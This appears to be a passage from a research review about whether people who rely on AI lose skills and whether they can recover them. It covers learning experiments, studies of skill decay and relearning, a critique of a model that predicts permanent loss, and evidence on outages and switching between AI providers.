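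Students without AI answered 56.3 per cent of the questions correctly on the day and 49.5 per cent a week later. Those who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 points higher on the day and 5.1 points higher a week later, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations each time. Their second essays were clearer and more relevant to the question, but the improvement in overall quality was not significant.

Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating explains at most about a third of the immediate gain. It would have helped little on the test a week later, which had different questions.

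The most likely reason for the gain is that AI did some of the writing, so students spent more of their time reading and searching. They used nearly the whole 35 minutes with or without AI. Outside a laboratory they might have stopped early, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that AI will raise learning overall. Students in the lowest quarter by previous grades or admission-test scores gained almost nothing.

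Chat records showed which students used AI for explanations and which had it do the work. AI greatly improved the first essays of the students who delegated, but their second essays showed none of that improvement. On the later knowledge test, the students who asked for explanations scored 0.29 standard deviations above the group without AI, and the students who delegated scored 0.19 above it. Neither result is significant on its own, and the sample is too small to distinguish between them. So even the students who delegated their writing showed no sign of knowing less about the subject than students who never had AI.

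### Customer-service agents during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm, which gave them an AI system that suggested replies during conversations. According to Tsipursky, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best agents.

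The outages were unplanned and happened while these agents were at work with real customers, which makes the study more realistic than most experiments. It is also less conclusive, because nobody randomly assigned the outages, and temporary interruptions can't show how long the skill would last if the system never came back.

The agents could see how a customer reacted to each suggestion and use what they learned in the next conversation. The tenant gets much less feedback on her letters.

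### Logic puzzles and the amount of help

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Irvine, varied how much help an AI gave. Its 132 participants worked out the order of six objects from a set of clues. During a 20-minute practice period, some could ask the AI to reveal the position of one object, some could ask for the positions of three, and some had no AI.

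People who could see three positions did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI, while those who could see only one did somewhat worse (p = 0.08). If more complete help did more harm, the people who could see three should have learned least. A single position may interrupt someone's reasoning without helping much, but the evidence for any difference is weak.

People's later results were more closely related to how often they asked for help. In the final test, heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for non-users with similar starting scores. Heavy users also took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78 for those non-users. Light users did no worse than similar non-users. Matching people by their first scores improves the comparison, but people who lose interest in the puzzles may both ask for more help and try less hard afterwards.

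The team's later experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, dealt with this problem by varying the penalty for requesting help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request lost a person either 0.1 or 0.18 points. People with the lower penalty asked about twice as often, though even this difference was statistically weak. Afterwards they took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for people with the higher penalty. All the groups were equally accurate, so a test that recorded only correct answers would not have detected the difference.

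People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the analysis controlled for this, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. This suggests that people can ask for help often without harm if they try the problem first, although here too they chose how long to try.

### Feedback that reduces requests for answers

Only a few experiments have tried to change how people use AI and then tested them without it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave 704 British residents fraction problems like Liu's. Their AI system offered guidance by default and gave complete answers only to people who explicitly asked.

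People with this system solved 62 per cent of the test problems, and people with no AI solved 65 per cent. The difference is not significant, but with about 140 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a loss as large as the six points in Liu's second experiment. Maier and colleagues point out that fewer than 40 per cent of the people with this system ever requested a complete answer, while 61 per cent of Liu's AI group said they had used the AI mainly for answers. Having to ask explicitly may have discouraged some people.

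Some participants also saw a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the AI, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but did not tell them to ask for less help. People who saw the messages requested complete answers on about one problem in nine, compared with one in six among the rest. They also scored around 5 points higher on the test, roughly the same as people who had no AI.

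Maier and colleagues assigned the messages at random, so their study is better evidence that how people use AI affects what they learn than any comparison between people who chose how to use it. The evidence is still fairly weak. The improvement in test scores was significant only in a preplanned one-sided test, and the fall in requests looks small for a gain of that size. The messages may also have helped by getting people to pay more attention.

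People who could earn 10 points for solving a problem without asking the AI for the answer, and only one point after asking for it, used the AI less. But they did not request significantly fewer complete answers or do better on the test. The incentive seems to have discouraged them from asking for useful guidance as well.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

A person can also do badly without AI because she learned a mistake from it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a medical-training experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which an AI system gave good advice on most cases but was consistently wrong about one kind of case. When people who had used the system worked alone, they got 26 per cent of those cases wrong, compared with 1 per cent among people who had never had the advice. Those who had used it also made the same mistake on new, ambiguous cases.

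This is mis-skilling. On the other cases, people who had used the AI made slightly fewer errors than those who had not, so the AI would have appeared only to help if the test had left out the problem cases. Similarly, the tenant's test would detect a wrong rule about repair deadlines only if the invented dispute depended on a deadline.

### Why the results differ

Experiments that controlled the kind of help give less support to the usual explanation, that answers harm learning but hints don't, than results from people who chose how to use AI. Students who had used Bastani's guided tutor did not reliably outscore those who had used the unrestricted chatbot in the exam. Revealing three positions did no more harm than revealing one, and Lira's participants learned from finished letters.

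The task probably matters as much, because only some answers show how to reach them. Someone who asks an AI to work out $(2/3 + 1/4) \times 3/5$ and copies down 11/20 sees nothing she can use on the next problem, unless she also reads the working. Someone who reads a good cover letter sees how to write one. It also matters whether the AI does the part of the task that the test measures. Liu's participants could have the AI solve fraction problems and then had to solve them on their own, whereas Contractor and Reyes's students could have it do some of the writing and still answer questions about what they had read.

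The studies also differ in whether people expected to work alone. Maier's participants knew that an unaided test was coming. So did Contractor and Reyes's students, who had a better chance of a prize with each correct answer. Liu's participants knew only that the AI would be missing for some problems. People who expect a test have a reason to learn from the AI's answers. Most people who use AI at home expect no test, so Liu's experiments are probably closer to ordinary use in this respect.

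The delay before the test may also matter. The losses that Liu and Bastani found appeared within minutes, while the gains in cover letters lasted at least a day and the gains in knowledge lasted about a week. If Liu's participants were mainly impatient after a run of instant answers, the loss could be gone by the next morning. But delay can't be the whole explanation, because Contractor and Reyes found a gain on the first day too. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse on a later test.

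Contractor and Reyes combined their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This average depends heavily on which systems researchers chose to test. Several of the experiments that showed gains used tutors or lessons designed for teaching, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a teenager asks an ordinary chatbot to do his homework.

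### Learning a skill and keeping one

Most of these experiments lasted between 15 minutes and a week, too short to reveal changes in how much people practise. A three-month study of chess clubs suggests that such changes matter. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30 per cent, while those whose system decided when to help improved by 64 per cent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students with help on demand also practised less. Both groups had AI, so the study can't show whether either would have done better without it.

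*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, using the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed more signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those with links to the teams in two leading contests. The paper suggests that these contests, which forbid AI, select people who use it to support their practice and exclude people who use it to avoid practising. But AI use was not randomly assigned, so programmers who were already improving slowly may have turned to it for that reason.

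These results are more relevant to the tenant's son than to his mother. If he lets an AI system write every letter and never reads the drafts closely, he will probably learn less than if he wrote some himself. If he tries first, asks for explanations or studies good drafts, he may learn as much as he would without AI, or more. The evidence is reasonably good for effects over a few days but thin for effects over the years a child takes to learn to write.

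The experiments show very little about the mother's case. Liu's participants had presumably learned fractions at school, but 15 minutes with an AI system is too short to count as disuse. Their lower scores more likely reflect missed practice or less patience than the loss of an old skill. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to recruit people who already write good letters, randomly assign some to use AI for every letter for a year or more, and then test everyone without it.

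## How fast skills fade and how long they take to regain

Even a year-long experiment of that kind could mislead if it tested people only on their first day without AI. Someone who has just lost the system may write a poor letter that evening and a good one two weeks later, after looking up the rules and practising on a few drafts. On one view, a skill still counts as an exit option if the person can recover it before the task is due. If so, a first-day test understates what people can do. But there is much less evidence on how long recovery takes than on how fast skills fade.

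### What savings measure

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first systematic study of forgetting in 1885, measured memory by how much less time he needed to learn something again. The result is called savings:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{relearning}}}{T_{\text{original}}}.$$

Someone who needed 40 hours to learn a skill and 10 hours to relearn it has savings of 75 per cent. Savings can reveal learning that a first-day test misses, because a person who fails the test completely may still relearn the skill faster than a beginner would learn it.

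Some early researchers tested on themselves how skills fade and return. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes how Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days restored his old speed, he needed 78 per cent fewer days to relearn the skill than he had first spent practising. Hill learned to type over five months, then tested how quickly he could relearn after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies usually couldn't match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to learn. But a few enthusiasts who trained themselves are a poor guide to the general public.

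Even with high savings, relearning a skill can take a long time. At 75 per cent savings, a skill that first took 40 hours to learn takes 10 hours to relearn, but one that took 2,000 hours takes 500. The number of hours needed to relearn the skill determines whether a person has an exit option.

People who never learned a skill have no savings, because they have no earlier learning to recover. Suppose the tenant's unaided letters have fallen to a score of 20, the same as her son's. She needs 10 hours of practice to get back to 60, while he needs the full 40 hours to reach it, though he might need fewer if he has read many good AI drafts. A single withdrawal test would give them the same score, but a researcher could distinguish them by giving both ten hours of teaching and testing them again.

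The same problem could hide a change in a whole population. Suppose 40 per cent of adults can write an adequate complaint today and another 40 per cent could do so after ten hours of practice. A generation later, 40 per cent can still write one, but only another 10 per cent could after ten hours of practice, because most of the others never learned. The pass rate on a test taken without practice is the same, but the share of people who could write a complaint with two weeks' notice has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent.

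### How much people lose over time

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of skill decay in 1998, drawing on 189 results from 53 articles. The table shows the average losses, in standard deviations, that Tatel reports for 178 of those results. A loss of one standard deviation would take a person from the middle of a newly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss |
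|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

(Tatel's text gives 1.40 for the last row.) These figures don't form a forgetting curve, because each row contains different studies of different tasks. People who had gone one to three months without practice had apparently lost less than people who had gone a week, which makes no sense for a single skill. Half the results come from intervals of a week or less, and only three come from intervals of more than a year, the period that matters most for someone who has used AI since school.

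People lost more skill on cognitive tasks (an average loss of 1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). This fits the flying studies by Mengelkoch and Casner, where procedures faded sooner than control of the aircraft. Accuracy fell by 1.02 and speed by only 0.33. Losses were similar for everyday tasks (0.93) and artificial laboratory tasks (0.98). Writing a complaint is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so on these averages the skill would fade fairly quickly.

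Tatel's own meta-analysis is much larger but covers only skills with a physical component, such as typing, surgery and sport. Its journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. The average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy and by 0.06 for speed. It took about 6.5 months for people to lose half of the accuracy they had gained in training, and about 13 months to lose half of the speed.

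These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill. In Tatel's dissertation, the length of the break explained only 14 per cent of the real variation between results for accuracy and 5 per cent for speed. Evidence on long breaks is also scarce, since only 14 of the 493 intervals in the studies were longer than a year.

Wang's 2010 meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, is closer to office skills because it covers training relevant to the workplace. The average loss across its 111 results was 0.38, much smaller than the losses Arthur and colleagues found, and the size of the loss had no clear linear relationship with the length of the break. According to Tatel, none of the breaks in Wang's data lasted longer than 180 days.

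These meta-analyses are reasonable evidence that people get worse at skills they don't use, often substantially within a year. They can't show how long people would take to regain those skills, because they compare scores before and after a break and don't measure retraining time.

### Soldiers who had to relearn their jobs

The US Army has a practical reason to study relearning, because in an emergency it can call up its Individual Ready Reserve, which consists mostly of people who have left active service. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, it recalled some who had entered this reserve within the previous 12 months. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) followed 241 of them through refresher training. Most performed well and showed little apparent loss of basic skills, and the time they had spent in the reserve generally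 made no difference.

The soldiers were scored on exercises during the training, so the scores don't separate what they had retained from what they had just regained. Evans also summarises a larger analysis of the 1991 recall, which found that job knowledge faded mostly within six months and weapons skills mostly after ten months.

*Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994), a later study, tested people before and after retraining. It used a 1993 exercise in which volunteers returned to an army base as if for a real mobilisation, and analysed results for 76 combat engineers, whose work includes laying mines and preparing explosives. Some had been out of the army for more than ten years. Half had served at least one full tour, while the others had been on active duty only for their initial training.

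Retraining took five days, each running from 4.30 in the morning to 10 at night. The last three days covered 18 engineering tasks in 27 scheduled hours of instruction, with about one instructor for every six soldiers and equipment for each soldier. The soldiers took a written test of job knowledge before and after training. The share who scored at least 70 per cent, which Wisher and colleagues counted as proficient, rose from 38 to 63 per cent. Scores didn't improve on questions about tasks that the training left out, so the gain probably came from the training and not from being back in the army or taking the test twice.

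The table divides the soldiers by experience and by whether they scored above or below the 50th percentile on the army's aptitude test. It leaves out six soldiers whose scores were missing.

| Soldiers | Proficient before training | Proficient after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 14 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
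| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 2 of 22 | 8 of 22 |

Soldiers with lower aptitude scores who had served a full tour did better on the first test than those with higher aptitude scores who had only initial training, but five days later the order had reversed. First-day scores also barely correlated (0.09) with the number of practical tasks soldiers later performed without a mistake or a prompt. This is good evidence that a first-day test misses something important, although the groups are small.

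The study gives less support to the assumption that most people can recover in time. More than a third of the soldiers were still below the standard after five days of intensive teaching. The soldiers did better on the practical tests, performing more than 80 per cent of tasks without error or prompting, but each test came straight after a demonstration. Wisher and colleagues warn that a soldier may be imitating an instructor from short-term memory, and they doubt that those who needed the most coaching could perform the tasks later without more teaching.

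The length of the soldiers' absence had no systematic effect on their scores before or after training. The army's plans at the time assigned people to a two-week course, a four-week course or several months of retraining according to how recently they had trained. The plans seemed to assume that a skill takes longer to regain the more it has faded, and Wisher and colleagues found little research for or against this. Their own result comes from a small group of volunteers doing step-by-step tasks, so it can't settle the question. But it suggests that the number of years the tenant has used AI would be a poor way to estimate how long they need to retrain.

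The first-day score is the right one to use for tasks so urgent that nobody has time to retrain. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5 per cent of medical students passed an assessment in first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying. Most might have passed again after an afternoon's refresher, but a person whose heart has just stopped needs help immediately.

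### Time to regain proficiency

For less urgent tasks, the measure to use is time to regain proficiency, which is how much practice a person needs to return to a set standard after disuse. The army study doesn't quite measure this because everyone had the same five days. Its results show how many soldiers had reached the standard by then, but not how many hours each needed.

How long a skill takes to regain depends first on the standard for having regained it. If a complaint letter needs a score of 50 to get a proper answer, the tenant should practise until she reaches 50, even if she once scored 75. One good letter might be luck, so a researcher could require two in a row about different disputes. A third letter a week later would show whether she had relearned the skill or was only imitating the last example she saw.

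How long it takes to regain a skill also depends on the practice schedule. Someone who is free all day can fit ten hours of practice into a weekend, but someone who can spare only an hour a week needs ten weeks and may forget some of what they practiced between sessions. A study should therefore report both the hours of practice and the number of days they took.

Some people never reach the standard, and leaving them out makes recovery look faster than it is. Suppose 100 people retrain for up to 40 hours. Sixty reach the standard after 10 hours, 20 reach it after 30, and 20 don't reach it at all. The average among those who succeed is 15 hours, but that figure excludes the 20 who failed. It would be better to report that 60 per cent had recovered after 10 hours and 80 per cent after 30, and that 20 per cent had not recovered after 40.

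A study should also record how much help and time people had to relearn a skill. The soldiers had instructors, equipment and all day to train. A tenant at home might have a library book and an hour after her children are in bed. If she relies on an AI system to write her letters and would also ask it to teach her, a sudden outage takes away both kinds of help. Someone who plans to leave because of a price rise can still use the AI as a tutor until her subscription ends.

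A withdrawal test could measure retention and some relearning with little extra work. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn. A test that asks a person to write several letters and reports only the average score mixes the two. If markers score each letter separately, the first score measures what she can do straight away, and her improvement over the next few letters gives an early indication of how fast she relearns.

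### Whether there is enough time

The tenant can recover her skill in time if

$$w + \frac{h}{p} + d \leq T,$$

where $w$ is the number of days she waits for a teacher or materials, $h$ is the hours of practice she needs, $p$ is the hours she can practise each day, $d$ is the number of days she then needs to write the letter, and $T$ is the number of days she has. Suppose she needs 10 hours, can practise for an hour each evening, has a guide on her shelf and takes two evenings to write. She needs 12 days in all.

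That is enough if her provider gives her a month's notice of a price rise. It is just enough if the AI system fails two weeks before a deadline and she starts that evening. It doesn't help if the system fails on the day the letter is due. If an outage lasts two days and her deadline is three weeks away, she can wait and doesn't need the skill. So a recoverable skill mainly protects people against long or permanent losses of AI access that come with some warning. Her son, who needs 40 hours, would take 42 days and miss all but the most distant deadlines.

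The recoverable-skill view works better for writing letters than for judging them, because a tenant who can't recognise bad advice has no reason to start practising. It also works better for one person than for everyone at once. With one teacher for every six learners, as in the army exercise, the country's 5,000 housing advisers could teach 30,000 people at a time. If two million people wanted to stop using AI for their letters and each needed a five-day course, the advisers would have to run it 67 times, which would take more than a year and leave them no time to advise anyone. *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options* (Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues, 1986) similarly recommends that plans for reservists' refresher training consider the time and resources available and how useful other forces would be.

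### A model that predicts permanent loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that once AI becomes good enough, people's own ability collapses, and that getting it back would take so long that the loss is practically permanent. They describe ability with the equation

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD.$$

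Here $H$ is a person's ability, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of tasks she gives to AI. The first term is learning, at a rate set by $\alpha$. It shrinks as she delegates more or when she has little ability to build on. Because of the small constant $\varepsilon$, someone who starts with no ability can still learn, but slowly. The second term is forgetting, at a rate set by $\beta$. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

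Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who follow these rules. Final ability averaged 0.59 when $K$ was 0.85, but only 0.16 when $K$ was 0.90 and 0.05 when it was 0.95. The fall was steepest near 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. To compare the threshold with real AI systems, they divided models' scores on four tests, including medical and bar examinations, by the scores of human experts. If the threshold is real, AI had passed it by March 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in 2025.

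Nobody has observed such a threshold. Park and colleagues themselves call it a "model-derived hypothesis" and say that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse. The evidence for the rates is weak too, because three of the four don't come from measured losses of ability:

- **Flying.** The model treats 38 per cent of pilots failing a task as a 38 per cent loss of ability over 20 years. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and every pilot slips from 76 to 74. All of them now fail, but they have lost less than 3 per cent of their score. Park and colleagues defend the shortcut by saying that nearly all the pilots could once do the task, but that shows only how many got worse, not by how much. The figure also matches a single task in Casner's study, which 6 of 16 pilots got wrong. Only one pilot failed to tune a radio beacon, and the same method would then give a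 rate of forgetting about seven times lower.
- **Satellite navigation.** The model assumes a 30 per cent loss of spatial memory over three years, which Park and colleagues call consistent with the correlation of −0.68 among Dahmani and Bohbot's thirteen returning drivers. A correlation shows how closely two things vary together, and the same figure could go with a large loss or a tiny one.
- **School mathematics.** The 17 per cent gap in Bastani's experiment probably reflects what the chatbot group failed to learn, but the model counts it as forgetting.

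The fourth rate comes from the Polish endoscopists, whose detection rate did fall by about a fifth. The model attributes the whole fall to lost ability, but the patients had changed, and experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did about as well after AI as before it. Park and colleagues also say the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but this compares a rate per session with rates per week and per month.

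Park and colleagues tested the learning equation against mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries. They took internet use as a proxy for delegation, and the equation fitted the scores closely. This is weak support for the threshold, because the learning equation doesn't contain $K$ and the scores end in 2022, before many pupils had used a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that scores may also have fallen for other reasons.

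The claim that lost ability is almost impossible to regain rests partly on a miscalculation. Park and colleagues say that a person with no ability who stops using AI would need about 2,000 units of time to reach an ability of 0.5. Solving their equation with their own values ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $D = 0$) gives

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx 92.$$

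The figure of 2,000 seems to come from assuming that learning stays at its slow starting speed, but in the model it speeds up as ability grows. A sensitivity analysis elsewhere in the paper puts recovery at 78 units. A person who delegates everything loses half her ability in about 23 units at the baseline rate of forgetting. Recovery is slower than loss, but not by enough to support the paper's claim that a society would need centuries of practice to undo a decade of delegation.

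The model also leaves out savings, the time a person saves by relearning a skill rather than learning it for the first time. In the model, speed of learning depends only on present ability, so someone who once wrote excellent letters relearns no faster than someone with the same score who never wrote one. Giving people who once had the skill a larger $\varepsilon$ could correct this. Park and colleagues suggest 0.25 for what an individual retains, and with that value the time to reach 0.5 falls from 92 units to 29. If the tenant has the larger value and her son the smaller one, her savings are about 69 per cent. The corrected model would predict a lasting problem mainly for people who never learned the skill.

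The proposal most likely to attract policymakers is that people should do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI, roughly one day in a working week. The paper's introduction says this would preserve most of people's ability. But in the simulation, people who began at about 0.8, where 1 is full ability, ended at 0.31 with the rule and 0.16 without it. Only a 40 per cent rule kept them above 0.5. These results also assume an AI capability of 0.90, which is lower than the paper's figure for every model it lists after GPT-4.

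The evidence that occasional practice helps is stronger than the evidence that 20 per cent is the right amount. In Tatel's meta-analysis, accuracy declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had some chance to use the skill during the break. To find out how much practice is enough, researchers could randomly assign people to write none, a tenth, a fifth or two-fifths of their letters without AI for a year. They could then measure the quality of each person's first unaided letter and the hours each person needs to regain their earlier standard.

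## When another provider can replace one's own skill

The tenant doesn't need to spend ten hours relearning how to write a complaint if a rival AI system can write it this evening. Whether a rival can do this depends on why she is leaving her old system. The table compares four alternatives for six possible reasons.

| Reason for leaving | Rival provider | Open-weight model on her laptop | Human professional | Her own skill |
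|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage on the day of a deadline | Yes, unless it fails too | Yes, if already installed | Rarely, because of queues | Yes, if in practice |
| Price rise | Yes, unless all prices rise | Yes, after setting it up | Yes, if she can pay or wait | Yes, after some practice |
| Ban on one company's product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system's behaviour changes | Yes, if she notices | Yes, since it changes only when she updates it | Yes, if she notices | Yes, if she notices |
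| The company fails | Yes, but perhaps without her records | Yes, with the same problem | Yes, with the same problem | Yes, with the same problem |
| Distrust of AI in general | No | No | Yes, if he works without AI | Yes |

For most of these reasons to leave a provider, a rival provider can replace a person's own skill, which supports the view that access is what counts. But the rival can fail at the same time as the first provider, and it doesn't help the person notice that she should leave.

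### Two services that fail together

Suppose two AI services are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or 53 minutes a year. Now suppose half of each one's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a fault at the same data centre. If $u$ is the share of time each is down and $c$ is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both are down for about

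$$cu + \big((1-c)u\big)^2 = 0.005 + 0.000025 \approx 0.5\%$$

of the time. That is 44 hours a year, about 50 times as long. Adding a third provider with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared fault takes down all three.

A backup that fails for different reasons than the tenant's AI system can protect her better than a much more reliable one that fails for the same reasons. Suppose the system is down 1 per cent of the time, and she is too ill or busy to write 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the system is working. Both happen at once only 0.05 per cent of the time, so she would be unable to get a letter written for about four hours a year. A model already running on her laptop has a similar advantage.

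Nobody seems to have published a figure for $c$. The best source of data is the registry in Wu's *AIDA* (2026), compiled from 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and internet infrastructure providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day total 887 hours at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic, each a little over 5 per cent of the period. These figures cover services that developers use, and many incidents affected only part of a service, so an ordinary user would have lost less time.

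Companies gave a cause in only 5 per cent of reports. Of those disruptions, 27 per cent came from a cloud supplier, so that percentage rests on few incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) similarly found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in Microsoft's language-model services. Rivals may use different data centres, so neither finding shows that they fail together, but they sometimes share a supplier. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Wu has released the registry, so a researcher could count the hours when several large providers were down at once.

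Switching providers can also cause a failure. Capacity overload accounted for 19 per cent of the disruptions with a stated cause, and a rival could be overloaded if millions of people switched to it during an outage. Some software resends failed requests to another provider, but *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes how simple versions can set off cascades of repeated requests. It also found that the most dangerous failures in such systems are mostly silent, meaning the software reports success but returns corrupted content.

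A user can't easily find out which suppliers her two providers share. Shelby points out that even a financial firm can't see this kind of shared dependency on its own or remove it with its own controls.

### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. Two studies used public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to see how Italian developers managed without ChatGPT, but their findings conflict.

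*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4 per cent relative to similar developers in the other two countries. Output fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently, but did not change significantly among more experienced developers.

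This could mean that skill protects people when a tool disappears, but experienced developers may have used ChatGPT less. Some of the overall fall may also have happened before the ban. Relative to the other countries, Italian output was 6 or 7 per cent higher two months before the ban than in the week before it, although that difference wasn't significant. The study's weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4 per cent compared with the last four weeks before the ban.

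Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the first four working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT with four working days the week before, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They found no significant change in overall output, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their changes. They suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or that it had distracted them.

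The length of the studies can't fully explain their different results. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effects, but their own estimate for the first week was already a fall of 8 per cent. The studies also used different comparison countries and different definitions of output and experience, and the results seem sensitive to such choices. An early version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a fall of around 50 per cent over two working days, using a sample of about 8,000.

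The ban is a poor test of whether a rival can replace a lost provider, because there were few rivals. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard were accessible, but both reached Europe after the ban, according to the launch dates Bonabi and colleagues give. Developers could have paid for GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Output fell by 5 per cent in projects using languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8 per cent in the others. Bonabi and colleagues consider these falls too similar to suggest much switching to Copilot. Some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT, since searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban.

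ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so few people could have lost a skill by relying on it. The ban therefore mainly shows how much output depended on having the tool.

### Outages and withdrawals since then

By 2025, anyone whose AI system failed had several others to try. Wu studied whether outages still interrupted work among people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when each new program is released and every trade it makes.

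On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 0.67 of its usual level (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92). It was 0.66 two days after the disruption and back to normal or above three days after. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent lower than usual. Programs already running kept trading.

So having rival providers available apparently didn't keep all the work going. But the blockchain doesn't show whether anyone switched, and many developers may have preferred to wait a few hours. The evidence is also less consistent than the main figures suggest, because in an hour-by-hour analysis, releases fell during OpenAI's outages but not significantly during outages at all AI companies taken together.

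*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of losing every provider at once. Ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students and young professionals, were asked to work for four days without any language model and keep a diary. Some postponed or abandoned tasks, and others accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several felt that asking another person for help was an imposition, although two who did so found it more useful than asking an AI.

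One student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study may have missed people when they would have struggled most. It also had no comparison group and didn't measure the quality of anyone's work. Still, it suggests that human help is less available in practice than it looks on a list of alternatives, perhaps because people are reluctant to ask for it.

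### Using several providers and relying on one

Many people already use more than one AI system. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people from technology forums and professional networks, and 82 per cent of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two. In another survey, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 86 per cent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 per cent had used Gemini, so at least 63 per cent had used both. But 58 per cent named ChatGPT as their main tool, compared with 25 per cent for Gemini.

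Switching providers is easy for a new question but harder for a dispute whose history is stored in the old system. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab. But a participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Gemini for hobbies because it already knew about their passion for birds and teaching another model would be tedious.

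Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 per cent. Of these, 44 per cent said they would keep their plan, 22 per cent would move to a cheaper one, 20 per cent would switch to a competitor, and 14 per cent would stop using AI tools. More of them said they would look for a cheaper way to use AI than said they would go without it, though people don't always do what they say in surveys, and these respondents were unusually keen users.

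People have many models to switch to. *State of AI* (2026) found that no single model dominated on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, and that both closed and open models had significant shares. But people who sign up for such a service have already made switching easy for themselves, so they may not be typical of AI users.

A local model takes more preparation. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures that users of open-source models reported, and found that the main difficulties came from the computing environment, configuration and deployment, not from flaws in the models. The paper doesn't show how often installations fail, since it looked only at failures. The tenant would still be wise to install her local model and write a test letter with it well before she needs it.

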